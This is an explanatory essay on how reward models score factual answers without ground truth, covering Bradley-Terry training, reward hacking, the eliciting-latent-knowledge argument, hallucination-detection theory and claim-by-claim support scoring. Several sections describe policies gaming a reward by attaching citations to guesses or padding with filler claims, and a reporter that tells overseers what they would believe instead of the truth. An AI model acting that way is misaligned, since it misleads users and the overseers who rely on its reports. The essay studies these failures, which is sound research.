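# What reward models learn in place of truth when nothing outside the text can be checked

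## Reward models, factuality and the absence of ground truth

A reward model is a program that takes a question and an answer and scores the answer with a single number. Developers of language models use that score in place of human judgement, because people cannot grade every answer that a training run produces. They train a model, called the policy, to earn high scores. A program can often check the answer to a sum or a coding problem, but when a question concerns a date, a dosage or a point of law, the reward model may have only the text of the answer to go on, with no answer key and no way to look anything up. Its score then depends on features that were associated with good answers in its training data, and a false answer can have those features too.

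### How preferences become a score

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard way to train a reward model. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same question, and a human rater or a language model marks one answer in each pair as chosen and the other as rejected. The developers then take a language model, add a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single number, and adjust the weights so that chosen answers tend to score higher than rejected ones.

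The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives every answer a hidden positive strength, and the probability that a rater picks A over B is A's share of the two strengths together. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r turns this into the logistic function of the score difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

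Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A about 73 times in 100. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, and the correction to the scores is nearly three times as large in the second case.

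The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same 0.73 probability as scores of 1.2 and 0.2, so there is no score above which answers are true, and the better of two false answers can get a high score. The formula has no term for truth, so truth affects the scores only to the extent that raters checked the answers.

Some reward models are trained more directly on whether answers are correct. An outcome reward model learns from answers labeled correct or incorrect and returns the probability that an answer is correct. Developers can also train an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on pairs in which the chosen answer is the correct one. Both kinds of model use the ground truth only during training. When they score an answer to a new question, they have only their weights and the text, as does a language model prompted to act as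 a judge.

Developers use the reward model's score in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm updates the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The usual objective is the average reward minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the starting model's. A large β keeps the policy close to the starting model. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), a paper on long factual answers, states the same objective for rewards that target factuality. The penalty is meant to limit over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to measure stalls or falls.

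### Factuality and its neighbours

An answer is factual if its claims are true, whatever the model believes, and honest if they match what the model believes. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) distinguish truthfulness from honesty by how one would verify each. Checking truthfulness means comparing a statement with the facts, while checking honesty means comparing it with what the system believes. They prefer truth as the standard, partly because it needs no theory of machine belief and partly because rewarding honesty leaves a loophole. A system that gains from saying something false could pass an honesty check by coming to believe it.

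Factual accuracy and honesty can diverge when measured. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) first gave models a prompt with a reason to lie about a fact, then asked about the same fact in neutral terms to establish what they believed. They measured accuracy by comparing the belief with the ground truth, and honesty by comparing the first answer with the belief. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). The honesty measurement requires eliciting a consistent belief from the model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats honesty as having no operational definition when researchers have no insight into what a model assesses to be true. A reward model that scores a finished answer normally lacks this information, which is one reason to evaluate factuality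 instead.

Plausibility is how likely a claim seems to someone who does not check it. Evans and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, an early large language model, repeating that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck. The claim is false, but it is familiar and fluently worded.

Support is a relation between a claim and a document that states or implies it. An inaccurate document can support false claims, and many true claims have no supporting document available. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) has separate benchmarks for staying within a supplied document and for answering factual questions from memory. OpenAI's o3 scored 36 percent on the first and 57 percent on the second, while Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62 and 31 percent. The benchmarks differ in difficulty, so the gap between one model's two scores means little, but if both measured a single skill,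 we would expect the same model to score higher on both.

### What the scorer can reach

How well a score can track factuality depends on the scorer's inputs. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) writes the two extremes as R(q, r), which takes a question q and a response r, and R(q, gt, r), which also takes a ground-truth reference answer gt. Scorers with a fixed set of documents or a live search tool fall in between.

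A text-only reward model has no external ground truth, but it can still do much better than guess. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gave reward models one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones to the same question. The leading systems picked the accurate answer between 67 and 87 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. The researchers labelled an answer accurate or inaccurate when two language models, judging separately, agreed on the label, and then spot-checked the results. The test therefore measures agreement with two other judges of text, plus whatever the spot checks added. Some of the wrong answers also came from models told to insert subtle errors, which may not resemble the errors that models make on their own.

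When an answer key is available, the scorer has to match two answers rather than know the fact. Scorers still make mistakes at this. On VerifyBench, the best ones judged about 96 percent of responses correctly, and about 88 percent on a harder set of responses over which strong models had disagreed. The matching can follow a fixed rule or use another model, and *TruthRL* (2025), a method for training models to be truthful, covers both. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) documents failures caused by the judge model's prior knowledge, even when it is instructed to go by the reference.

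The answer key isn't perfect either. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The set includes a question only if two people independently reached the same answer and their sources came from at least two websites. A third person then answered 1,000 of the questions, and the team estimated from the disagreements that about 3 percent of the entries were faulty. In one case, two reputable sites gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. The labels still count as ground truth here because somebody checked them against a record.

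Live search also lets the scorer check claims against outside information, though less reliably. *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2023) presents a reward model, Themis, that can call Google Search before it scores. In one of the paper's examples, ordinary reward models all gave a correct answer a low score, while Themis looked the matter up and gave it a high one. The example was hand-picked, so it doesn't show how often this happens. *OpenFC* (2026), a fact-checking system that searches the open web, is trained with a reward that gives up to 1 point for the right verdict, up to 0.15 for efficient tool use, and 0.05 for correct format. Training a scorer that searches therefore also requires claims with known verdicts. The designers also had to stop search outages and corrupted results from counting against sensible searches. Search results can be missing or wrong, and the scorer must interpret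 them. But they are evidence from outside the answer, retrieved for the specific claim, so live search does not count as lacking external ground truth.

Scoring answers against supplied documents is a borderline case, because the scorer can check an answer against the documents but cannot check the documents themselves. In one of the rewards compared in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), a language model extracts the claims from an answer, a keyword search finds the four most relevant passages for each claim in a collection assembled beforehand, and the language model decides whether the passages support the claim. This is clearly more than judging prose, and if the collection is sound and covers the question, support comes close to truth. But when the documents are wrong, out of date or silent on the point, even a careful scorer will reject true claims or accept false ones.

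*KnowRL*, one of the training methods that *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) re-examines, computes its factuality term from Wikipedia pages that it fetches by title. Open questions come without a title, so there is no page to fetch and the term carries no signal. On those questions, the nominally document-based reward depends on something other than documents.

### Proxies and reward hacking

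A proxy for truth is a measurable feature that earns reward because it tends to accompany truth. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) use the term reward hacking for cases where optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. Let J1 be a policy's expected return under the proxy and J2 its expected return under the true reward. They call the two rewards hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that J1(π) < J1(π′) while J2(π) > J2(π′). Switching from π to π′ then raises the expected return under the proxy but lowers it under the true reward.

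Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where cleaning each room has a true value of 1. If the owner rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, though the true values are 1 and 2. This proxy is hackable because a higher score can come with a lower true value. A proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom is not hackable. It omits the kitchen, but no choice of rooms with a strictly higher proxy score has a strictly lower true value.

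Such safe omissions are rare. If the policy can randomise freely over its actions, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. This is because expected return is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. When two linear functions point in different directions, some change in behaviour nearly always raises one and lowers the other. Non-trivial unhackable pairs do exist when the policy must come from a finite set.

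Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is very strict, since a harmful move may exist without training ever finding it. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) start from a base policy under which the proxy and the true reward correlate, and call the proxy hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as the less strict of the two. For factuality, it means that a reward model is hackable if the fully trained model ends up less factual than the model that training began with.

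A policy can hack a reward without making false claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* includes a reward, FactGRPO, that combines a term for factuality with a weaker term for relevance. In long biographies, this reward rises with the number of filler claims, which are supported but irrelevant to the question, so a policy can raise its score by padding.

### Four answers to one question

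One of the SimpleQA questions asks for the day, month and year in which the RIAA, the American recording industry's trade body, certified Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* Gold. The reference answer is October 23, 2018. Changing the month gives a false answer, and adding an illustrative citation to each gives four:

| | With a citation | Without a citation |
|---|---|---|
| True | October 23, 2018, according to the RIAA's certification database. | October 23, 2018. |
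| False | November 23, 2018, according to the RIAA's certification database. | November 23, 2018. |

A scorer with the answer key can separate the rows immediately, and one with live search can try to find the database entry. A text-only scorer has only two cited sentences that name different months. If the database had said November instead, the true answer would be false and the false one true, but a scorer with the same weights would give both sentences the same scores as before. Because the source's content is not among the scorer's inputs, the citation gives it no direct way to tell which answer is true.

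A reward model may be able to check a date indirectly, since the date may have been in the text used to train the underlying language model. But that kind of memory is patchy. On the hard questions in Cheng and colleagues' memory test, all answerable from Wikipedia, the best model of late 2025 was right 76 percent of the time and GPT-5 was right 56 percent of the time.

A toy scorer shows how memory and citation interact. It adds m points when the date agrees with its memory and c points when the answer has a citation, with both starting at zero. Suppose it is trained on pairs in which raters chose the true cited answer over the false uncited one. The score difference is m + c, so the Bradley-Terry loss raises m and c equally. Nothing in these pairs indicates which feature earned the preference. Adding pairs in which both answers are true and raters reasonably chose the cited one raises only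 c.

Suppose training ends with m = 0.4 and c = 1.4. The true cited answer correctly wins with a score of 1.8. But the false cited answer scores 1.4, while the true uncited one scores 0.4. The difference is 1, as in the earlier worked case, so the scorer assigns a probability of 0.73 to the false answer being better. On a question too obscure for the scorer's memory, m drops out, and the true and false cited answers tie at 1.4. A policy that also lacks the date can still score 1.4 by attaching a source to a guess. A policy that always gives the false cited answer has a higher proxy return and a lower true return than one that always gives the true uncited answer, which meets the condition in Skalse and colleagues' definition.

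*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) collects examples from the literature of spurious preferences for confident tone, length and style over content. These preferences could arise in the same way, wherever raters' choices correlated with those features. In the toy case, the remedy is to train on pairs that rank the true uncited answer above the false cited one, which would push m up and c down. Someone has to look up the date to build those pairs.

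## Whether text alone can settle what is true

Someone had to look up a date to correct the toy scorer. Without such checks, developers have only text and raters' opinions of text. Two arguments imply that no amount of this material guarantees a scorer that tracks truth. The underdetermination argument concerns what a training loss can distinguish, and a theorem from 2025 concerns what a learner can infer from true statements.

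### The direct translator and the human simulator

The best-known version of the underdetermination argument comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), published by the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. It describes an AI system that guards a diamond. Part of the system, the predictor, takes camera footage and a planned sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show next. If a thief is going to swap the diamond for a convincing fake, the predictor must represent the swap somewhere in its computation, even though the footage will look normal. Developers therefore add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be confident of the answer.

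Two different reporters would do well in this training. The direct translator puts what the predictor has computed about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator uses only the forecast footage and answers with what a person watching it would conclude. Both are right whenever people can tell what happened. When the fake fools people, the direct translator reports the theft, but the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

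The same argument applies to reward models:

1. Developers train the scorer only on raters' choices between pairs of answers.
2. In every training pair, the answer that looks truer to the rater is also the truer one.
3. The loss depends only on the scores of the answers in those pairs.
4. A scorer that ranks by truth and a scorer that ranks by what raters would believe can therefore give every training pair the same score difference, which makes their losses identical.
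5. On new questions, the two can disagree wherever raters would be wrong.

The training data therefore do not determine which scorer the developers get. That depends on the model's inductive bias, the tendency of its architecture, starting weights and training algorithm to settle on some solutions rather than others.

Premise 2 is generous, because raters make mistakes. Suppose both scorers score the two answers in every pair one point apart, and raters choose the false answer in 20 pairs out of 1,000. The scorer that ranks by raters' beliefs has a loss of 0.31 on every pair. The scorer that ranks by truth has the same loss on most pairs but a loss of 1.31 on the 20 mistaken ones, so its average loss is 0.02 higher. As Christiano and colleagues point out, any labelling mistake favours the human simulator, because it copies the mistake.

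The diamond case is easier than the reward model's in one respect, because the predictor is assumed to have the relevant fact. A language model may contain no information about an obscure certification date, in which case a direct translator would have nothing to translate.

Developers might hope that inductive bias favours truth, or try to make it do so. A penalty on complexity might favour the direct translator, but only while the predictor is small enough. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones, but that dictionary grows with the predictor and eventually becomes more complex than the simulator. Christiano and colleagues find a penalty on computing time more promising, though they have a counterexample to that as well. Another proposal rewards reporters whose answers are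 sensitive to the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample of a simulator that uses this state as a random seed for choosing among the stories that fit the footage.

Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a proposal as soon as they can describe one coherent situation in which it fails. Their counterexamples therefore don't show how often ordinary training would produce the direct translator. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, which restates the argument using a question-answering model, describes the choice between translator and simulator as inscrutable or a coin flip, but the argument doesn't imply even odds. If anything, the odds may favour the simulator in language models, because pretraining on human text already rewards predicting what people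 will say.

The most direct remedy is to make premise 2 false by including pairs in which raters would be wrong and someone has checked the truth. Christiano and colleagues consider a version of this in which the person who planned the tampering, and so knows what happened, labels the footage. These labels penalise a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an ideally thorough observer, who thinks of every trick a human could think of. That gap is serious for a superhuman security system, but a scorer that matched an ideally thorough human would be a great improvement for a question about a record certification.

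### The detection game

The underdetermination argument is about raters' labels. A separate hope is that a large enough body of true text would suffice to distinguish truth from falsehood. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) formalize this idea as a mathematical game in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*.

They model the world as a set K of true statements. The detector has a list of candidate worlds, L1, L2 and so on. An adversary picks K from this list and also picks G, the set of statements the language model under test can produce. The model hallucinates if G contains any statement outside K. The adversary then reveals the members of K one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, as long as every true statement eventually appears. After each one, the detector may check finitely many times whether a given statement belongs to a given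 candidate world or to G, and then guesses whether the model hallucinates. The detector detects hallucinations in the limit if, whatever the adversary picks, all its guesses are correct from some point on.

E. Mark Gold introduced an older task, identification in the limit, in 1967. The learner receives the same stream of true statements and must eventually name K and never change its answer after that. Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection in the limit is possible for a collection of candidate worlds exactly when identification is.

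Turning an identifier into a detector is easy. Once the identifier has settled on K, the detector searches all possible statements for one that is in G but not in K. Turning a detector into an identifier is harder, because no true statement will ever contradict a candidate that contains all of K and more. The learner can discard any candidate that lacks a statement from the stream, and it gives each remaining candidate to the detector as though it were a language model's output. The detector eventually flags the candidates that are too large, and the learner names the earliest one on the list that survives both tests.

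Dana Angluin showed in 1980 which collections of candidate worlds allow identification. Each world needs a tell-tale, a finite set of its own statements that is not fully contained in any smaller candidate within that world. Once the whole tell-tale has appeared, the learner can guess that world without the risk that the truth is some smaller part of it.

Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the game with numbers in place of statements. World Li contains the multiples of i. If K is the even numbers, a model that outputs multiples of 4 does not hallucinate, while one that outputs multiples of 3 does, since 3 is odd. They are wrong, by their own criterion, to add that no detector exists for this collection. The number i alone is a tell-tale for Li, because any candidate that contains i also contains every multiple of i. The learner can therefore guess the world whose index is the smallest number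 seen so far. When K is the even numbers, 2 must eventually appear and nothing smaller ever will. This mistake in the example does not affect the theorem.

In one collection that does fail, statement n is "the lighthouse was lit on night n". In one candidate world the lamp burned every night. For each n there is another world in which it burned for the first n nights and then went out for good. The model under test asserts that the lamp burned every night. The adversary repeats the statement for night 1 until the detector flags the model, as it eventually must, because the lamp may have gone out after that night. The adversary then does the same with the statement for night 2, then night 3, and so on. The full stream covers every night, so the model's assertion is true, but the detector flags it infinitely often.

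Hallucination can be detected if false statements are included and labelled. In this version of the game, the adversary goes through every possible statement, true and false, and labels each one correctly. The detector flags the model as soon as a statement labelled "false" is in G. If the model hallucinates, G contains at least one such statement, and the adversary reaches it after finitely many steps. If the model does not hallucinate, the detector never flags it. This works for every countable collection of worlds. In the lighthouse case, the label "false" on the statement for night 11 is enough.

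The detector in this proof succeeds only after someone has labelled the relevant falsehood, so it does no inference. Karbasi and colleagues present the result as theoretical support for training on human feedback. But the proof requires correct labels, and raters who judge only the text supply opinions, which may be wrong in exactly the cases that matter. Their paper leaves open how many labels a detector needs and what happens when some are wrong.

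### Testing the premises

Several of the game's simplifications help the detector, which makes its failure more striking. It has unlimited computing power and no deadline, and the corpus of text it learns from contains no errors. But the lack of a deadline also makes the positive results weak. In the game with multiples, the learner is right as soon as 2 appears but can't know it, because 1 could still turn up.

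The detector's job is harder when an adversary chooses the order of the reports. The adversary can withhold night 11 for as long as it likes, so the lack of a report about that night is not evidence that the lamp was out. Suppose instead that a newspaper reports nine in ten lit nights, chosen at random. If the lamp were still burning, the chance of ten nights in a row without a report would be one in ten billion. Karbasi and colleagues state that their results also hold for randomly generated data, but a learner that knows a source's reporting habits has information that the game does not provide.

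The result also depends on which worlds are on the list. According to *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026), identification is impossible even for the collection of all regular languages, a basic class of patterns in computer science. A learner can do better by favouring some worlds over others. If it always assumes the smallest world consistent with the text, it will eventually be right about every lighthouse world except the one in which the lamp never goes out. This preference is again an inductive bias, and the learner cannot tell from true statements alone whether it is correct.

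The premise that matters most for reward models is that the detector must certify everything a language model could ever output, in a game with no prompts. A reward model only has to rank two answers to one question. A scorer that had memorised true reports for the first 1,000 nights would judge any claim about those nights correctly, but it could not certify a model that makes claims about every night.

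### Text that calls other text false

Ordinary text contains corrections, denials and fact-checks, so in principle the corpus could already supply the labelled false statements. Suppose that every statement has a denial, that each candidate world contains exactly one of the two, and that an error-free corpus eventually includes every true statement. The corpus then eventually includes a denial of each false statement, which serves as its label. The lighthouse problem cannot arise under these assumptions, because dropping a statement from a world means adding its denial, so no world can be a strict subset of another.

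Real text contains far too few denials for this. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) analyses a news corpus in which annotators marked whether each article presents an event as having happened. Of the 71,274 mentions with a definite verdict, about 2 percent concerned events that the article reports as not having happened. Most false claims are never denied. For example, probably no one has published a sentence denying that *Cry Pretty* went Gold on November 23, 2018.

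Denials can also be false. When two pages contradict each other and neither is known to be reliable, the learner knows only that they disagree. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that receives pairs of items and knows that exactly one item in each pair is positive, but not which. A hypothesis and its opposite fit the same pairs, so no learner can tell them apart if both are candidates. Contradictions do link statements. If A contradicts B and B contradicts C, then A and C are either both true or both false. Checking one statement would settle every statement linked to it, but the check has to come from outside the pairs.

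Pairs of statements that disagree can still be more useful than a list of supposed truths. Suppose that exactly one statement is false and the learner has to find it. A list that may contain one error can include every statement, so the learner can't tell which one is false. But every correct pair includes the false statement, so Li and colleagues can find it by counting how often each statement appears, even when a finite number of the pairs are wrong.

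### Reliable authors and representations of truth

The case for learning truth from text starts from the observation that some authors make more errors than others. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that reliable sources share features such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model can predict text better by inferring what kind of author wrote it, and in doing so it forms an internal representation of a truthful persona. Under this persona hypothesis, the model can separate true from false only if truthful authors share such features.

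To test this, they fine-tuned Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on true answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Human evaluators found that the share of truthful answers to unrelated questions from the same set rose from 32 to 58 percent. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 7 percent, and fine-tuning on ordinary trivia questions did not raise it. But on a different set of misconceptions, the model fine-tuned on true answers improved only from 54 to 59 percent, well within the margin of error. The researchers also note that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, a pattern a model can learn without grasping what is true.

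Their experiment with artificial authors isolates the role of clustering. Each author wrote equations using operators, each of which had one correct and one incorrect meaning. When the training data included a group of authors who were right about nearly everything, the model correctly extended a reliable author's behaviour to an operator the author had never used. When each author was right about a different set of operators, the model gave mostly false answers for the most truthful author, because the most similar author in its training data was wrong about the new operator.

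Joshi and colleagues do not know which features make up the persona in real models, or whether those features are spurious. This is a serious gap for a text-only scorer, because the false date with a citation to the RIAA's database sounds as much like the work of a reliable author as the true one does.

Ravfogel and colleagues offer an explanation that does not depend on style. If false statements tend to occur near other false statements, a model predicts text better by tracking whether the passage so far has been true. In their simplest setting, each training example contains two facts. With probability ρ both are correct, and otherwise both are random. When there are very many possible answers, a model that infers which case it is in saves this many bits on predicting the second fact:

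H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The saving is a full bit at ρ = 0.5 and about 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99. Even the smaller saving was enough for small models to develop an internal signal that separated true from false examples, though this happened long after they had memorised the facts. When every example was correct, the signal did not emerge in models that could adjust all their weights. An error-free corpus would therefore have removed the false examples these models learned from, even though it looks like an advantage in the detection game.

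This account has two weaknesses. First, "truth" in these experiments means the answer that appears most often for a subject, so a misconception that outnumbered the fact would count as true. Second, the researchers' evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text comes from the news corpus described above, where an accurate report that a match did not take place counts as a false event. That evidence therefore shows that denials cluster, whether or not they are true. Their test on Llama 3 8B, a pretrained model, is more relevant. The model gave the correct answer about 4.5 times less probability after two false sentences than after true ones.

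Other evidence comes from probes, simple classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal activations, using statements already labelled true or false. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published truth probes with a classifier that has access only to the wording. After training on comparisons of numbers, the wording classifier scored 0.49, which is chance, on statements about Spanish translations, while the probes scored 0.97, so wording evidently can't explain the probes' result. The probes did much worse when trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" ones, scoring 0.07 for a model with 13 billion parameters and 0.55 for one with 70 billion.

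Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, find that such probes are reliable mainly for facts a model can recall. In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" classified similar sentences almost perfectly but got nearly every sentence with "not" wrong. In the middle layers, it handled both. Probes failed when judging a statement required counting or arithmetic with intermediate steps.

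Pretrained models may also represent truth and human belief separately. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), a probe for what people in a past era believed is nearly perpendicular to the truth probe, though the paper cautions that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood. If the two signals are distinct, a reward model built on such a network could use the truth signal to become a direct translator or the belief signal to become a human simulator. The probes found the truth signal using checked labels, which raters' preferences do not supply. Some methods search for it without labels by looking for judgements that fit together.

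Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tests whether predicting text favours truth. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one from an error generator. A model's score is the probability it gives the correct solution, divided by the total probability it gives that solution and every wrong one the generator could produce. A model that reproduced the training frequencies would score 50 percent.

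With random errors, the largest model in the main test (86 million parameters) scored 59 percent, and smaller ones scored below 50. When a single false rule generated all the errors for a type of problem, models of every size scored between 43.5 and 48.8 percent. Krestnikov attributes this shortfall from 50 percent to the false solutions being shorter. The one exception was a rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in each problem, where models favoured the correct solution for unknown reasons. The problem persisted in models of up to 3 billion parameters, where a learnable pattern in the errors lowered the score from about 55 percent to about 43. Prediction can therefore favour truth over scattered mistakes, but it gives little protection against consistent falsehoods, which include many popular misconceptions.

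### What the arguments exclude

The two arguments rule out a general guarantee that text alone can settle what is true. Raters' choices cannot distinguish truth from what raters believe if the two never differ in training, and true statements cannot determine which possible world is the actual one if the list of possible worlds is rich enough. More data of the same kind does not help in either case.

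Neither argument rules out text-only scorers doing well on particular questions, as they did in Malik and colleagues' test. The evidence from authors, probes and training suggests they are most likely to do well on facts that many sources state, that a model can recall without calculation, and that people get wrong in many different ways. They are least likely to do well on misconceptions that reliable-sounding sources repeat, and on details that hardly anyone has written down. Developers cannot tell from the score which kind of question is being scored, so to know how accurate a scorer is, they have to check a sample of answers against something other than text and opinion.

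## Evidential support as a proxy

Scorers most often check answers against documents. A document supports a claim if it states or implies the claim, and a scorer can reward an answer for the share of its claims that the documents support. The scorer then only has to compare two pieces of text, which is much easier than knowing the facts. But the score measures only agreement with the documents, which may be wrong or incomplete.

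### Support and truth

*Cry Pretty* went Gold on October 23, 2018. The table shows how a scorer that reads perfectly would judge the true date and a false one, given each of three illustrative documents.

| Document | "October 23" (true) | "November 23" (false) |
|---|---|---|
| The RIAA's entry, which gives October 23 | Supported | Contradicted |
| A fan page that gives November 23 by mistake | Contradicted | Supported |
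| A concert review that gives no date | Not settled | Not settled |

When the scorer checks against the RIAA's entry, the supported claim is the true one. The fan page is mistaken, so it supports the false claim and not the true one. The concert review gives the scorer no grounds for either verdict. Most scorers only separate supported claims from the rest, so a true claim that no retrieved page states gets the same label as a false one.

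Reputable sources also make mistakes. Two reputable sites disagreed about Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve, so at least one must be wrong, and an answer copied from it would be false even though a source supports it.

Support would be equivalent to truth under three conditions. The first is a reliable source, one that states only true things. The second is correct entailment judgement, in which the scorer accepts a claim exactly when the documents state or imply it. The third is complete evidence, meaning that the documents state or imply every true claim an answer might make. The first two guarantee that every accepted claim is true, because whatever follows from true statements is true, but a rejected claim could still be true. If the evidence is also complete, the scorer accepts every true claim, so any claim it rejects is false. Even then, this guarantees only the truth of individual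 claims, and an answer made up entirely of true claims can miss the question.

Selective quotation can defeat the check even when the source as a whole is accurate. Suppose a trial report states that patients on a drug had a third fewer headaches than those on a placebo, then adds in the next sentence that the difference came entirely from one clinic's faulty records. An answer that repeats the first sentence passes a check against that sentence, although the second sentence invalidates the finding. The danger is greatest when the policy chooses the quotation, because it can earn reward by leaving out the second sentence. But a scorer that retrieves its own evidence can also cut the text between the two sentences. In one of the tests in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, a reproduction study by Amatya and colleagues, the scorer read Wikipedia articles in 25-word windows.

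### Scoring an answer claim by claim

*EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of reinforcement learning for evidence-backed answers to WebGPT (2021) and GopherCite (2022). OpenAI trained WebGPT, a version of GPT-3, to search the web and cite what it found. DeepMind's GopherCite backed its answers with quotations. Both projects relied on people to judge answers alongside their sources, but people are slow, expensive and sometimes swayed by the mere presence of a citation. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that having a person check one long answer costs $4.

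FActScore (2023) automated the check for biographies. It splits a biography into atomic facts, each a single piece of information, and reports the share that a knowledge source such as Wikipedia supports. SAFE (2024) and VeriScore (2024) follow roughly the same steps. SAFE extended the approach to other topics. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, leaving out opinions and advice, and looks for evidence with Google Search.

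The scorer begins by extracting claims. A sentence such as "She won it in 1998" can't be checked by itself, so SAFE rewrites vague references and VeriScore reads the neighbouring sentences. Amatya and colleagues still found errors in VeriScore's extraction. It treated bare song titles in a singer's biography as claims and marked them as supported. In another biography, it counted "was a community leader" twice because the second version had a typo. When they ran it twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers.

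Next, the scorer retrieves passages for each claim. VeriScore, as Amatya and colleagues used it, reads ten web search results. If the search misses a page that supports the claim, the scorer counts the claim as unsupported.

A language model, or a smaller model trained for natural language inference, then classifies the claim as entailed by the passages, contradicted by them, or neither. Entailment has to cover the whole claim, so a passage that confirms the album and the award but not the date does not support the claim about October 23.

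Finally, the scorer turns these verdicts into a number. If it extracts T claims and finds support for S of them, precision is S/T. An answer with 15 supported claims out of 20 has a precision of 0.75, but an answer whose only claim is supported has a precision of 1. To avoid rewarding answers that make very few claims, VeriScore also computes recall as min(1, S/K), where K is the number of supported claims needed for full recall, and takes the harmonic mean of the two. With K at 20, the longer answer scores 0.75 and the one-claim answer about 0.10. K is somewhat arbitrary because it is the median number of claims in whichever set of answers the researchers are comparing. Amatya and colleagues found that changing K could move the score of identical answers by more than 0.1.

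The number of correct claims also matters in practice. OpenAI's 2025 chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows that 12.9 percent of GPT-4o's claims were incorrect, compared with 9.6 percent for its successor, gpt-5-main. But the number of correct claims per response also fell, from 6.8 to 5.9.

Laboratories still evaluate their models in this way. For OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.6* (August 2026), a grading model with web access checked answers to three sets of difficult prompts for factual errors. One set represented fact-heavy conversations, another came from conversations users had flagged for errors, and the third covered medicine, law and finance. The updated GPT-5.6 Sol had error rates roughly 60 percent lower than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three. OpenAI chose the prompts to provoke errors, so the results do not show how often users encounter them.

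The card reports both the share of claims with an error and the share of responses with at least one. These shares can be very different. If each claim had an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong, 64 percent of 20-claim responses would contain at least one error.

A grader also needs a rule for claims it can neither verify nor refute. VeriScore counts them as unsupported. A grader that flags only errors it can demonstrate would let them pass, so an obscure falsehood would score better under that rule than under VeriScore's. OpenAI counts claims that the grader identifies as having a factual error, which suggests that it uses the more lenient rule.

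### Training on support

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) turned claim-level scores into training data. For each question that called for facts, their policy wrote several answers, and a scorer with retrieval computed the share of correct facts in each. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the chosen and rejected answers in a preference pair, unless they differed too much in general quality. They then trained the policy on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which doesn't require a separate reward model. Llama-2 70B reached a FActScore of 47.9 on biographies, compared with 42.3 after ordinary preference training. On general instructions, a GPT-4 judge preferred its answers to those of the ordinarily trained model 51.2 percent of the time.

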